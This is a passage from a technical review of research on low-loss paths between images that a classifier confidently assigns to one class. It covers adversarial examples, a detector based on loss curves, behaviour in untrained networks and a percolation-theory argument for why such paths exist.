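Vrabel and colleagues also tested the procedure on GoogLeNet with their two synthetic golf-ball images, one partly recognisable and the other containing only fine patterns. The straight line between them crosses a barrier. After one round of optimisation, both new segments were free of barriers, even at thresholds several orders of magnitude stricter than 0.001.

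Two such different synthetic images are easier to join than two photographs of the same fruit. Vrabel and colleagues attribute the absence of secondary barriers to the near-zero losses at the endpoints, and the arithmetic of the loss supports this. When the loss is small, it grows by a factor of about 2.7 for every unit by which the class's logit lead shrinks. For a photograph with a loss of 0.0001, the lead can shrink by only 2.3 units before the loss crosses the threshold of 0.001. For a synthetic image with a loss of 10⁻⁹, which an optimiser can reach by continuing to push the logit up, the lead can shrink by 13.8 units. A dip in the lead that would push the loss over the threshold on a path between the photographs could therefore leave it well below the threshold on the path between the synthetic images.

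How easily the two synthetic images connect therefore depends as much on how far the optimiser had pushed them as on any closeness between them. The comparison with photographs would be fairer if the optimisation of both synthetic images were stopped at a loss of about 0.0001 before the rounds were counted.

Vrabel and colleagues show one such pair, for the class "golf ball". If the loss also stays low between the sampled points on the path, this pair proves that two optima with little visible in common can belong to the same connected piece of the class-optimal set. One pair doesn't show how common such connections are, or whether other classes behave the same way. Testing this would require making many images for each class, pairing them at random and reporting how many pairs connect at a fixed δ.

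### Photographs on other networks

The evidence on photographs covers more types of network. The first version of the paper by Vrabel and colleagues, from September 2024, showed results for GoogLeNet and ResNet18. The published version adds a vision transformer (ViT), a small convolutional network (CNN), and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), in which every unit in a layer receives input from every unit in the layer before.

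| Network | Dataset | Design or training | Joining two photographs of a class |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | ImageNet | Pretrained convolutional network | One round lowered the peak at least tenfold |
| ViT | ImageNet | 16-pixel patches; no heavy regularisation | One round lowered the peak at least tenfold |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | Convolutional network with shortcut connections | One round lowered the peak at least tenfold |
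| MLP | CIFAR-10 | Hidden layers of 4,096, 4,096, 2,048 and 1,024 units | Many barriers tiny from the start, some exactly zero |
| CNN | CIFAR-10 | Four convolutional and two fully connected layers | One round lowered the peak at least tenfold; some barriers tiny from the start |
| Heavily regularised ViTs | ImageNet | Altered training images and extensive pretraining | Typically three or more segments between photographs with losses of at least about 0.05 |

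Vrabel and colleagues found a low-loss path for every pair they tried. However, the tenfold reduction can still leave a peak far above δ. If the loss on the straight line peaks at 2, the reduced peak is 0.2, which is 200 times δ, and more rounds may be necessary. They present these results as representative examples rather than as a success rate on a random sample. They used their large sample of 5,000 pairs of photographs to measure barriers on straight lines, not to test the bypass.

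The zero barriers found on the MLP did not generally occur in more advanced networks. Vrabel and colleagues suspect that some CIFAR-10 test images also occur in the training data, and that the network has memorised them. Rounding may also contribute, because in the 32-bit arithmetic that most networks use, a loss below about 0.00000006 becomes exactly zero. In a two-class network, this happens once the correct class's logit exceeds the other by more than about 16.6. An overconfident network could therefore have a measured barrier of exactly zero on a line where its logits vary considerably.

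The heavily regularised ViTs are at the other extreme, because even the photographs they classify most confidently have losses well above δ. Vrabel and colleagues describe their experiments on these networks as non-extensive. The extra segments may mean that the low-loss regions of these networks have a more complicated shape. They may also be needed because the endpoint losses are so close to whatever higher threshold one chooses. Running the procedure on an ordinary ViT with endpoint losses also near 0.05 would help separate the two explanations.

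Two other kinds of endpoint also tend to require extra rounds, namely adversarial examples and synthetic images made for an untrained network.

### Bending the whole path at once

The bypass procedure repairs a path at its worst point and leaves the rest straight. Gu and Borovykh (2023), in *On original and latent space connectivity in deep neural networks*, instead adjusted many points together using the nudged elastic band method. This method comes from the simulation of atoms and molecules, where it finds the lowest-energy route between two stable states. Draxler and colleagues had earlier used it to connect networks in weight space.

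For images, the loss takes the place of the energy. The aim is to find the path whose highest loss is as low as possible:

p* = arg min over paths p of [max over images x on p of L(f(x), c)]

The method places a number of pivot points along the straight line from A to C and keeps the two ends fixed. It then moves all the pivots repeatedly. In its standard form, two forces act on each pivot:

- The loss gradient pushes it towards lower loss, but only at right angles to the path.
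- A spring pulls it along the path towards whichever neighbour is farther away, which keeps the pivots evenly spaced.

Without this separation, the pivots would slide into the low-loss areas near A and C, leaving none on the barrier, and the springs would pull the path across the inside of every bend. The hyperplane in the bypass procedure also prevents this sliding. A single bypass round is like an elastic band with one movable pivot and no springs.

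The pivots affect one another only through the springs and the direction of the path, so the band, like any gradient method, still finds a local solution and can miss a completely different route that would be better. But it can follow a curved region of low loss that a path with one bend would have to leave.

Gu and Borovykh fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 and tested 25 pairs of inputs from the same class. Their search minimises the cross-entropy loss, but they counted a path as successful if the network predicted the right class at every point. This criterion tests whether the path stays in the decision region, not whether its points are class-optimal. They also ran the search in hidden layers, where a path connects the two inputs' activations and only the later layers process the points in between.

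| Where the path runs | A straight line is enough | A curve is necessary | No path found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input space (pixel values) | 19 | 6 | 0 |
| Intermediate layer | 14 | 11 | 0 |
| Last hidden layer | 25 | 0 | 0 |

In input space, the curves appeared after very few iterations. As with the jackfruit, the images on the curve looked similar to the misclassified blends they replaced.

Straight lines succeeded in the last hidden layer in 25 out of 25 cases because the layer after it is linear. In a ResNet50, the logits are a linear function of the last hidden layer, apart from a constant. Along a straight line in that layer, the class's lead over each rival therefore changes at a constant rate, so if the lead is positive at both ends, it is positive everywhere between them. This holds for any network with a linear final layer, trained or not. Gu and Borovykh expected straight lines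 to succeed there, and they see the contrast with the input space as support for the idea that deeper layers make classes easier to separate, but the result would have been the same however poorly the network had separated the classes.

The cross-entropy loss is a convex function of the logits, and a convex function reaches its maximum over a line segment at one of the ends. The barrier gap on a straight line in the last hidden layer is therefore always zero.

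The figures for the intermediate layer come from an early part of the network, where the representation consists of 802,816 values (256 grids of 56 by 56), more than five times as many as a 224 by 224 colour image contains. The representations of actual images fill only a thin subset of this space, so a path through it need not correspond to any series of images. Gu and Borovykh trained decoders to turn hidden representations back into pictures, but a decoder returns a picture even if the classifier could never compute that representation from an image. The 11 curves in this layer show how the later layers divide up their input, but they don't provide 11 further connections between images.

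It is also unclear whether straight lines succeed less often in the intermediate layer than in the input space. With 25 pairs, the 19 successes in the input space are compatible with an underlying rate of about 57 to 89 per cent, and the 14 in the intermediate layer with a rate of about 37 to 73 per cent. No pair failed to connect, but if the pairs are a random sample, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 11 per cent. Gu and Borovykh acknowledge that more experiments are needed to establish whether every pair in a class connects.

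### Photographs as stepping stones

A path can also be built without optimisation by joining straight lines at real photographs. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) checked the straight line between every pair of ships in a test set that its network classified correctly. The prediction remained "ship" along 89 per cent of the lines. The ship with the fewest such direct connections had 220, and every pair was connected by a chain of one or more such lines.

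The rate is higher than the 19 out of 25 that Gu and Borovykh found, but they used a different network and far fewer pairs, and their sample was not limited to ships. Rates may also vary within a single class. *Neural Expansion* (2026) gives examples from an MLP trained on handwritten digits, which predicts a 6 all the way along some lines between two images of a 6 but predicts several other digits at points along others.

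Ship photographs can be connected without a pattern that an optimiser has tuned to the network, like the one in B′. Every image on the ship paths is either a photograph or a plain blend of two photographs. This result applies only to that class and network, and only to the predicted label, since the study did not require the loss to stay low.

Work on predicted labels has since grown much larger. Fawzi and colleagues had already built paths by splitting a failed line at an intermediate point and repeating the process on both halves. Swaminathan and Akgün used this method for the edges of the surfaces they studied in six ImageNet networks, including both convolutional networks and transformers. Their 6,000 four-sided loops contain 24,000 paths between images with the same predicted label. For 61 of the loops, they had to substitute other images of the class or rerun a missing result, so the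 total is not a success rate for pairs chosen in advance. They also set no limit on the loss along the paths.

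## How do paths to adversarial examples differ from paths between photographs?

An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed slightly, often invisibly to people, so that the network misclassifies it. If the change makes the loss for the wrong class low enough, the image is class-optimal for that class, whatever it looks like to a person. Vrabel and colleagues found that low-loss paths also connect such images to real photographs of that class. But the straight line from an adversarial example to a photograph crosses a much higher loss barrier than the line between two photographs, and the low-loss path has more bends.

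### A revolver that GoogLeNet calls a golf ball

Their example starts with a low-loss photograph of a golf ball, A, and a photograph of a revolver, K. They optimised K for the class "golf ball" on GoogLeNet much as they optimised bypass points, but let K move in any direction. A person still sees a revolver in the resulting image, K′, but GoogLeNet predicts a golf ball.

One round of the bypass procedure gets around the main barrier between A and K′, but both new segments have secondary barriers well above δ = 0.001. The path between the two jackfruit photographs did not need a second round. Vrabel and colleagues report that repeating the procedure on each segment removes the remaining barriers, although their figure does not show the final path.

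Paths between photographs also needed extra rounds on heavily regularised vision transformers, so these aren't unique to adversarial examples. The revolver is a single case, and the larger experiment measured only straight lines, so neither shows how many rounds adversarial pairs usually need.

### Barriers on 10,000 straight lines

For that experiment, Vrabel and colleagues drew seven pairs of validation photographs from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They dropped the two pairs per class with the largest difference in loss, which left 5,000 pairs, and computed the loss at 250 steps along the line between each pair. For the adversarial pairs, they replaced one photograph with an image from another randomly chosen class, optimised for 512 iterations towards the other photograph's class. They filtered these pairs in the same way.

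| Loss on the straight line | Two photographs | Photograph and adversarial example |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier height, mean | 2.27 | 5.82 |
| Barrier height, median | 1.79 | 5.99 |
| Barrier gap, mean | 1.00 | 5.19 |
| Barrier gap, median | 0.47 | 5.30 |
| Loss of the worse endpoint, mean (height minus gap) | 1.27 | 0.63 |

The class still has a probability of about 17 per cent at the median peak between two photographs, but only 0.25 per cent at the median peak on the way to an adversarial example. That is not far above the 0.1 per cent that each class would have if all 1,000 were equally likely. With 5,000 pairs of each kind, the difference is too large to be due to chance.

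The last row of the table follows from the others. The gap is the height minus the larger endpoint loss, so subtracting the mean gap from the mean height gives the mean larger endpoint loss (this doesn't work with medians). In real–real pairs, the photograph with the higher loss has an average loss of 1.27, which is more than a thousand times δ and corresponds to a probability of 28 per cent. A few photographs with very high losses could inflate this average, but even if every photograph with a loss above δ had a loss of 10, about one pair in eight would contain one. If their typical loss were 2, more than half the pairs would. Many of these photographs are therefore not class-optimal by the paper's own threshold, so the comparison is between adversarial examples and ordinary photographs of a class.

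The filter doesn't prevent this, because it only removes pairs whose losses differ too much. Two photographs with high but similar losses, such as 3.0 and 3.1, would pass. In an adversarial pair, the optimiser has probably brought one loss close to zero, so the filter removes the pairs whose photographs have the highest losses. This may partly explain why the average loss at the worse endpoint is only half as high for adversarial pairs.

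High endpoint losses also make the gap between photographs look small, because the gap excludes the loss at the worse endpoint. Barrier height is a safer measure because high endpoint losses can only raise it. The photographs still have the lower barriers. Repeating the experiment with photographs whose losses are all below 0.001 would give a cleaner estimate of the difference.

### The visible revolver or the hidden pattern?

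The two kinds of pair differ in what the images show, as well as in whether an optimiser has altered one of them. A blend of two golf-ball photographs usually still shows a golf ball. The image halfway from A to K′ is half golf ball and half revolver, with the adversarial pattern at half strength. The barrier may therefore come from the revolver rather than from anything peculiar to adversarial examples.

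A barrier requires the network to respond nonlinearly. Suppose "golf ball" leads "revolver" by 14 in the logits at A and trails it by 14 at K, and the pattern adds 28 at full strength. If the network responded linearly, the two photographs' contributions would cancel at the halfway point and the half-strength pattern would add 14. The lead would be 14 along the whole line, so there would be no barrier. At a loss of 5.99, "golf ball" trails its strongest rival by about 6 if that rival has nearly all the remaining probability, which is 20 below the linear prediction. Either the revolver counts for more than half in the blend, or the pattern loses much of its effect there.

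A faint adversarial pattern can still have an effect. In *The Odds are Odd*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) gradually added an adversarial pattern to its own source photograph and found that the wrong class's score typically rose relative to the right class's at a nearly constant rate. If GoogLeNet behaves the same way, the shortfall comes from blending in the second photograph, which the pattern was not fitted to.

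To separate the effect of the visible content from that of the optimisation, an experiment would have to vary them independently. Vrabel and colleagues measured two of the four combinations:

| What the second image shows | Unaltered photograph | Photograph optimised for the class |
|---|---|---|
| The chosen class | Mean height 2.27 | Not measured |
| Another class | Not measured | Mean height 5.82 |

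The missing combination at the top right is easy to produce by using the same optimiser to change a second photograph of a golf ball for the class "golf ball", by about as much as it changed the photograph of the revolver. If optimisation alone creates high barriers, they should rise towards 5.8; otherwise, they should stay as low as those between unaltered photographs.

The combination at the bottom left requires unmodified photographs of other things that GoogLeNet mistakes for golf balls. High barriers for these photographs would suggest that the visible content is responsible. Such mistakes are probably rare at a loss below 0.001, and some of the photographs may contain a golf ball in the background. An easier test would keep the adversarial images but choose source classes by how closely they resemble the target, for example by perturbing a photograph of one spaniel breed until GoogLeNet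 classifies it as another. If the visible content is responsible, the barriers should be lower when the two classes look more alike.

*Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* reports straight, high-confidence paths to images with visible content from another class, which shows that such content does not always create a barrier. But the method behind those paths was designed to preserve the network's confidence, so we can't infer from them what happens with an ordinary attack.

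### Detecting attacks from loss curves

A detector needs only a reliable difference between clean and attacked images, whatever its cause. Vrabel and colleagues built one from the loss curves:

1. Choose one low-loss reference photograph for each class in advance.
2. Run the network on the image under test and note the predicted class.
3. Compute the loss for that class along the straight line between the image and the class's reference photograph.
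4. Append the image's logits, sorted from highest to lowest.
5. Pass these numbers to a nearest-neighbour classifier, which compares them with labelled examples of clean and attacked images.

They tested it on a benchmark from *SpectralDefense* (Harder, Pfreundt and colleagues, 2021). The network under attack is VGG-16, with a test accuracy of 83 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 72 per cent on CIFAR-100. The benchmark keeps only test images that the network classified correctly before a successful attack. It pairs each attacked image with its original, so guessing whether an image had been attacked would be right half the time.

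The benchmark uses five attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel value by the same amount in a single step. The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many smaller steps, and projected gradient descent (PGD) does the same from a random starting point. DeepFool looks for the nearest decision boundary and stops as soon as the prediction changes. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that produces a misclassification.

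The table compares the loss-curve detector with the best of five other methods for each attack. The first number is accuracy and the second is AUC, both in per cent. AUC is the probability that the detector gives a random attacked image a higher suspicion score than a random clean one.

| Dataset and attack | Loss-curve detector | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 69.8 / 76.8 | 99.6 / 100 (LayerMFS) |
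| CIFAR-10, BIM | 95.2 / 98.6 | 99.2 / 100 (LayerMFS) |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 91.8 / 97.4 | 98.3 / 99.9 (LayerMFS) |
| CIFAR-10, DeepFool | **91.4 / 96.9** | 86.1 / 92.2 (LayerPFS) |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner | **93.7 / 98.3** | 86.8 / 93.3 (LayerPFS) |
| CIFAR-100, FGSM | 67.3 / 72.8 | 99.5 / 100 (LayerMFS) |
| CIFAR-100, BIM | 84.3 / 92.5 | 97.1 / 99.5 (LayerMFS) |
| CIFAR-100, PGD | 88.9 / 95.2 | 97.0 / 99.7 (LayerMFS) |
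| CIFAR-100, DeepFool | 86.8 / 94.0 | **89.2 / 95.3** (Mahalanobis) |
| CIFAR-100, Carlini–Wagner | **92.9 / 97.3** | 89.0 / 94.7 (Mahalanobis) |

LayerMFS and LayerPFS, both by Harder and colleagues, break the network's internal feature maps into waves and classify the waves' magnitudes and phases, respectively. The Mahalanobis method measures how far an image's activations lie from the average for a class.

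Vrabel and colleagues' loss-curve detector outperforms the others in three of the four cases involving the two more advanced attacks, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner. They say it outperforms the others on both attacks, but the Mahalanobis method is better on both measures for DeepFool on CIFAR-100. On FGSM, the loss-curve detector comes last on both datasets.

The comparison somewhat disadvantages the new detector, which uses one classifier for all five attacks, while the benchmark trains a separate one for each. This matters because a detector fitted to one attack can fail on another. When Harder and colleagues trained LayerMFS on Carlini–Wagner images and tested it on DeepFool images, its AUC was only 33 per cent, worse than guessing. The new detector also doesn't need access to the network's internal layers, although it has to run the network once for every point on the loss curve.

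According to Vrabel and colleagues, FGSM, BIM and PGD are harder for their detector because they only push the image away from the right class. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner also lower the loss for a particular wrong class, which the researchers say creates a more distinct barrier. The results for BIM and PGD don't fit this explanation well, since the detector did better on both than on DeepFool on CIFAR-10.

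The good results on DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner may also have a simpler cause. Both attacks stop at or just beyond the decision boundary, so the two leading classes are almost tied in their images, and the loss for the predicted class is about 0.69 (ln 2) or higher. A correctly classified photograph usually has a much lower loss. The loss curve includes the image's own loss at one end, so the detector could recognise these attacks from that value alone, even if there were no barrier along the line.

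Vrabel and colleagues found that they could drop the logits for these two attacks, but the curve still includes the endpoint loss, so this doesn't settle the matter. A better check would compare the full detector with one given only the endpoint loss. Another would continue each attack until confidence in the wrong class reached, say, 99.9 per cent. *ADDMU* (2022) reports a test of the second kind on text classifiers. It found that two leading detectors were picking out inputs near the decision boundary, not adversarial examples as such. When the attacks continued to a set level of confidence, both detectors scored worse than random guessing.

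Nobody has tested the loss-curve detector against an attacker who knows how it works. Vrabel and colleagues acknowledge that it could fail, but say they skipped the test because the detector isn't differentiable, so an attacker can't follow its gradient directly. However, the loss at each point on the line is differentiable, so an attacker who knew or guessed the reference photograph could lower the loss along the whole line and make the curve resemble that of a clean image. Roth and colleagues did run such a test on their own detector, which adds random noise to an image and measures how the logits shift. On one CIFAR-10 network, it detected 99.1 per cent of ordinary attacks, but only 71.4 per cent when the attacker took the noise into account.

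### Do adversarial examples lie near the edge?

In the published version of their paper, but not the first, Vrabel and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples lie closer to the edge of the class-optimal set because they started as images of another class, and that this weakens their connections to real examples. This is plausible for an attack that penalises large changes, because once the image is inside the set, changing it much further mostly adds to the penalty.

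They did not measure any distance to the edge of the set, and barrier height is a poor substitute. If an image is near the edge, the straight path from it to A may leave the set early, but being near the edge doesn't explain why the loss then climbs to 6. Conversely, an image could be deep inside one part of the set and there could still be a high barrier on the straight line to another part.

The suggested cause is also doubtful. Synthetic images made from noise start outside the set too, yet one round was enough to join the two synthetic golf balls. Noise doesn't seem to be any closer to the set than a photograph of another class. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) measured distances to the "perceptual manifold" for the class "truck", roughly the inputs that a network classifies as trucks. Across a range of models, photographs of other classes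 were consistently slightly closer to it than random noise was. How far the optimiser continues after it enters the set may therefore matter more than where it starts.

Other researchers have measured distances to the edge of the decision region, with mixed results. Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Classification*, added random noise to images and recorded the highest noise level at which at least 70 per cent of the noisy copies kept their label. For goldfinch photographs on VGG-16, this level averaged 0.0146, compared with 0.0011 for adversarial versions. On AlexNet, an older network, the figures were 0.0155 and 0.0049. Along the line from one goldfinch to its adversarial version, the tolerance for noise dropped sharply where the prediction changed. These results support the hypothesis, at least for large networks. In the smallest networks that Bell and colleagues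 trained on handwritten digits, adversarial examples tolerated more noise than the originals, apparently because attacks had to distort the images heavily to succeed.

Roth and colleagues instead measured the distance from each image to the nearest decision boundary, in a network trained on CIFAR-10. The distance averaged 0.37 for adversarial examples made with PGD and 0.27 for the original photographs, so the photographs were slightly closer to a boundary.

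The two findings are compatible because the distance to the nearest boundary depends on the most vulnerable direction, while random noise moves an image in typical directions. A photograph can therefore be very close to a boundary in a few directions and still keep its label under heavy noise. Roth and colleagues found that an adversarial example sits in a narrow cone, surrounded in most directions by the class it came from. Noise therefore changes its label much more easily than a photograph's, even if its nearest boundary is no closer.

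How close an adversarial image lies to a class boundary also depends on the attacker's aims. *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (2019) found that real photographs need only a few gradient steps to reach the boundary of a randomly chosen class. Ordinary adversarial images were just as close, but those optimised to withstand noise were farther away.

All these measurements concern the edge of the decision region, where the prediction changes, rather than the edge of the class-optimal set, where the loss reaches δ. Researchers could test the second edge directly by matching adversarial examples and photographs for loss, then comparing how much noise, or how small a step in the worst direction, is needed to raise the loss of each above δ. They could also keep optimising K′ until its loss fell from, say, 0.0005 to 10⁻⁹, and measure the line to A again. If closeness to the edge causes the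 barrier, the barrier should shrink. If the barrier hardly changes, the visible revolver becomes the more likely cause.

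## Why do paths exist even in untrained networks?

Low-loss paths do not require training. Vrabel and colleagues found one in a network that still had its random starting weights. They suggest that such paths come from the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions, and support this with an argument from percolation theory, the mathematics of clusters in random grids.

### The experiment on random weights

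In an untrained classifier, a class is only the number of an output, so no photographs belong to it and both endpoints had to be synthetic. Vrabel and colleagues used a ResNet18 with ten outputs and inputs of 32 by 32 pixels. They optimized faint random noise with Adam until the loss for the chosen class fell below 0.0005. The straight line between two such inputs crossed a barrier. One round of the bypass procedure left secondary barriers on both new segments. A second round removed them and gave a path of four segments with a loss below 0.001 throughout.

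Vrabel and colleagues report that untrained networks often need extra rounds, which the thresholds may partly explain. From an endpoint with a loss of 0.0005, the class's logit lead can shrink by only 0.7 before the loss crosses 0.001, compared with 2.3 for the low-loss photographs. Comparing path complexity in trained and untrained networks would require endpoints with equal losses.

The optimiser failed to converge on an untrained GoogLeNet. The researchers think this is probably because the inputs are larger, but the number of classes may matter too. To reach a loss of 0.0005, the target class's logit must exceed those of nine equal rivals by 9.8, but those of the 999 rivals in a standard ImageNet network by 14.5. The evidence from untrained networks therefore covers only one input size, so it can't test the theory's main prediction that connections become more likely as the dimension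 grows.

In the one successful case, a low-loss path joins two class-optimal inputs of a network with random weights, which has learned nothing about golf balls or anything else. The existence of such a path in a trained network therefore cannot by itself be evidence that the network has learned anything. A difference between trained and untrained networks, such as lower barriers after training, might be evidence of learning.

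### How barriers change during training

Vrabel and colleagues looked for such a difference over the first 30 batches of a ResNet18's training (a batch is the group of images used for one weight update) and over the first 30 epochs (full passes through the training data). They used only synthetic inputs because a barely trained network performs poorly on photographs. For each class, they made five pairs of images with a looser loss threshold of 0.005 and measured the loss along the straight line between the images in each pair.

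The average barrier fell early in training, then levelled off while the variance grew. The researchers attribute this to several competing effects. They also note that barriers depend on the endpoints' losses.

The distance between the endpoints could also affect the barrier. If training makes the logits more sensitive to the pixels, the optimiser can reach the threshold with smaller changes to the starting noise. The two finished images may then be closer together, which leaves the loss less distance over which to rise. Reporting the distances alongside the barriers would help separate this effect from a change in the shape of the low-loss regions. The experiment tested only straight lines, so it does not show whether training reduces the number of rounds.

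### Percolation and the critical density

Suppose each square in a large grid is filled with probability p, independently of the others. Filled squares that share an edge belong to the same cluster. When p is small, all the clusters are small. As p rises past a critical density, a giant cluster appears that stretches across the grid, however large the grid is. Some filled squares still lie in small clusters outside it.

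The same model, called site percolation, works on a grid of any dimension. *Expansion for the critical point of site percolation* (Heydenreich and Matzke, 2019) lists critical densities from computer simulations: about 0.593 in two dimensions, 0.312 in three and 0.047 in twelve.

The density falls because a cell in d dimensions has 2d neighbours. Imagine exploring a cluster outwards from one cell. Each newly reached cell has at most 2d − 1 unexplored neighbours, and on average p(2d − 1) of them are filled. If that number is below one, the cluster dies out. In high dimensions, where a cluster seldom loops back on itself, the critical density should therefore be close to 1/(2d). Heydenreich and Matzke proved the first three terms of the expansion:

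p_c = 1/(2d) + (5/2)/(2d)² + (31/4)/(2d)³ + …

For inputs with 3,072 dimensions, the critical density is about 0.00016. For 150,528 dimensions, it is about 0.0000033.

### From a network to a grid

Vrabel and colleagues state their conjecture for a network with random weights. They argue for it in the case of a single output between 0 and 1, which could be the probability of one class, and they use the difference between two outputs as the loss instead of cross-entropy. Take two inputs, chosen without regard to the weights, whose outputs differ by at most δ′, where δ′ is smaller than δ. The conjecture is that, as the dimension d grows, a continuous path almost always joins them along which the output stays within δ of a fixed value. In symbols:

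Pr(x₀ and x₁ are δ-connected, given |f(x₀) − f(x₁)| ≤ δ′) = 1 − O(exp(−d δ̃))

Here δ̃ is of the same order as δ, and O(…) means "at most a constant times". The probability of failure would therefore shrink exponentially as the dimension grows.

The argument has four steps:

1. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix and applies a function with a limited slope, so it can stretch a distance by at most some fixed factor. Multiplying the factors for all the layers gives a number M such that |f(x + Δx) − f(x)| ≤ M‖Δx‖. A function with such a bound is Lipschitz continuous.
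2. Divide the input space into cubes with sides of length ε/√d. The longest diagonal of each cube is ε, so the output varies by at most Mε inside it. Make ε small enough for this variation to be negligible.
3. Label each cube with an interval that contains all its outputs, chosen from the overlapping intervals [0, δ], [δ/2, 3δ/2], [δ, 2δ], …, [1 − δ, 1]. For δ = 0.001 there are 1,999 of them.
4. Find a chain of adjacent cubes with the same label from x₀ to x₁. Any path that stays inside the chain keeps the output within one interval of width δ.

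Two outputs are certain to share an interval only if they are at most δ/2 apart, so the construction needs a slightly stricter limit on δ′ than the conjecture states. This is easy to fix, but showing that the chain exists is harder. Vrabel and colleagues assume that each cube is labelled at random, independently of its neighbours, and that each label has probability p of roughly δ. The cubes with a given label are then the filled cells of a percolation grid.

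### How many cubes lie outside the giant cluster?

Let P be the probability that a cube with the right label belongs to the giant cluster. A neighbour connects the cube to that cluster if it has the same label, with probability p, and belongs to the cluster itself, with probability P. If d neighbours do this independently, the probability that none of them does is (1 − pP)^d, or about exp(−dpP). With q = pd, this gives

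P = 1 − e^(−qP)

P = 0 always solves this equation. The right-hand side starts at zero with slope q and then flattens, so a second, positive solution exists only if q is greater than one. Physicists call this a mean-field calculation because it ignores closed loops in the grid. *Critical site percolation in high dimension* (Heydenreich and Matzke, 2019) proves that independent site percolation shows mean-field behaviour near the critical density when the dimension is high enough, which supports this step for independent labels.

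To see how fast the excluded share shrinks, write Q = 1 − P. The equation becomes Q = e^(−q) e^(qQ). When q is large, qQ is small, and e^(qQ) is close to 1 + qQ. Collecting the terms in Q gives

Q ≈ e^(−q) / (1 − q e^(−q))

so the leading term is e^(−q), as the conjecture requires. Vrabel and colleagues print 1 − qQ where 1 + qQ belongs, and a denominator of 1 + qe^q instead of 1 − qe^(−q). These appear to be slips. For q = 3.07, their printed fraction gives 0.07 per cent, but the equation itself gives 5.5 per cent. Their conclusion that Q is of order e^(−q) survives.

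The calculation also counts d neighbours for each cube, but a cube in a grid has 2d. The last column of the table corrects this by replacing q with 2q.

| Dimension d | Density p | q = pd | Matching cubes outside the giant cluster, d neighbours | The same, 2d neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.001 | 3.07 | 5.5% | 0.2% |
| 3,072 | 0.0002 | 0.61 | No giant cluster | 65% |
| 3,072 | 0.0001 | 0.31 | No giant cluster | No giant cluster |
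| 150,528 | 0.0001 | 15.05 | About 3 in 10 million | About 8 in 100 trillion |

Two matching cubes connect through the giant cluster only if both belong to it. In the first row, with d neighbours, the probability that both do is 0.945 squared, or about 89 per cent. At CIFAR-10 size, a connection is likely in this model but not guaranteed, and a tenfold drop in density removes the giant cluster. At ImageNet size, almost every matching pair connects in the model, even at the lower density.

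### Labels that depend on one another

Vrabel and colleagues call their argument a proof sketch and acknowledge that independent labels are unrealistic. The assumption also contradicts the argument's first step, because neighbouring cubes share a face, and the outputs on that face must lie in both cubes' intervals. If the 1,999 labels were independent, the intervals of two neighbours would meet in only about 5 cases out of 2,000. In the other cases the output would have to jump, which a continuous function cannot do.

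The researchers expect the true connectivity to be higher than the independent model predicts, because nearby inputs tend to have similar outputs. They do not prove this, and positive correlation doesn't always increase connectivity. Suppose that the labels in a 12-dimensional grid depend on only three of the coordinates. Cubes that differ only in the other nine always have the same label, so the correlations are never negative. But connecting two cubes now requires a path through what is effectively a three-dimensional grid, where the critical density is 0.312 instead of 0.047. If a tenth of the cubes have the right label, most of them join one giant cluster when the labels are independent, but they form many separate clusters when the labels are correlated in this way.

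The same can happen in a network whose output depends on only a few combinations of pixels, since extra pixels add no new ways around an obstacle. Other correlations guarantee that paths exist. In a single-layer network whose output rises steadily with one weighted sum of the pixels, the inputs that keep the output within a given interval form a flat slab, which is always in one piece. The effect depends on the kind of correlation. *Variation of the critical percolation threshold with the method of preparation* (2015) describes a similar dependence in a model where existing clusters attract or repel newly filled cells, which changes the critical density.

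### Smooth random functions as a better model

A Gaussian field is a random function whose values at any set of points follow a joint bell-curve distribution. *Critical Points of Random Neural Networks* (2025) explains that fully connected networks with suitably scaled random weights approach such fields as their layers widen. Theorems about percolation in Gaussian fields are therefore more relevant to untrained networks than theorems about independent cells.

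Some of this work supports the conjecture. *Existence of an unbounded nodal hypersurface for smooth Gaussian fields* (Duminil-Copin, Rivera and colleagues, 2021) studies smooth, positively correlated fields whose correlations fade quickly with distance. The set of points where such a field has a given value never contains an unbounded connected piece in the plane, but in three or more dimensions it does for every value close enough to the field's average. One such piece passes near almost every part of the space. Extra dimensions therefore help unbounded connected pieces form even without independent cells.

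The theorem doesn't guarantee that two points in unbounded pieces are connected, because there could be more than one such piece. Duminil-Copin and colleagues conjecture that there is only one, but have not proved it. They also could not use a standard property of independent percolation, that any pattern in a small area has at least some minimum probability, whatever surrounds it. This property can fail in a smooth field because the surroundings can almost completely determine the values inside.

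The theorem covers values near the average, whereas a class-optimal input has an extreme output. *Percolation of thick points of the log-correlated Gaussian field in high dimensions* (2024) reports that, in sufficiently high dimensions, the set of points where a log-correlated Gaussian field is exceptionally high may contain an unbounded path. But this field is too rough to have an ordinary value at each point, so the result doesn't carry over to a network with a continuous output.

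Vrabel and colleagues also cite research on the Gaussian free field, which assigns correlated random numbers to the cells of a grid. *Phase transition and level-set percolation for the Gaussian free field* (Rodriguez and Sznitman, 2012) proved that the cells above a given height have a critical level in three or more dimensions. *High-dimensional asymptotics for percolation of Gaussian free field level sets* (Drewitz and Rodriguez, 2013) then showed that the critical density falls roughly as 1/d, much as it does for independent cells.

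This support is less direct than it looks, because the proof relies on the free field approaching a field of independent values as the dimension grows. The cubes in a network are far from independent, since they must be small enough for neighbours to have almost the same output. Positive correlation also doesn't prevent high values from forming isolated regions, since the free field has only finite clusters above its critical level.

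The correlations in a random network also depend on its design. In *Fractal and Regular Geometry of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), Di Lillo, Marinucci and colleagues calculated the size of the boundary around the inputs whose output exceeds a given level. For common activation functions, which transform the signals between layers, the expected size can shrink to zero, stay constant or grow exponentially as layers are added, depending on a single number that describes the network. A long boundary does not necessarily mean that these inputs form many separate pieces, but a proof that covers all these networks would have to deal with both nearly constant and wildly fluctuating outputs.

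### Does the experiment support the theory?

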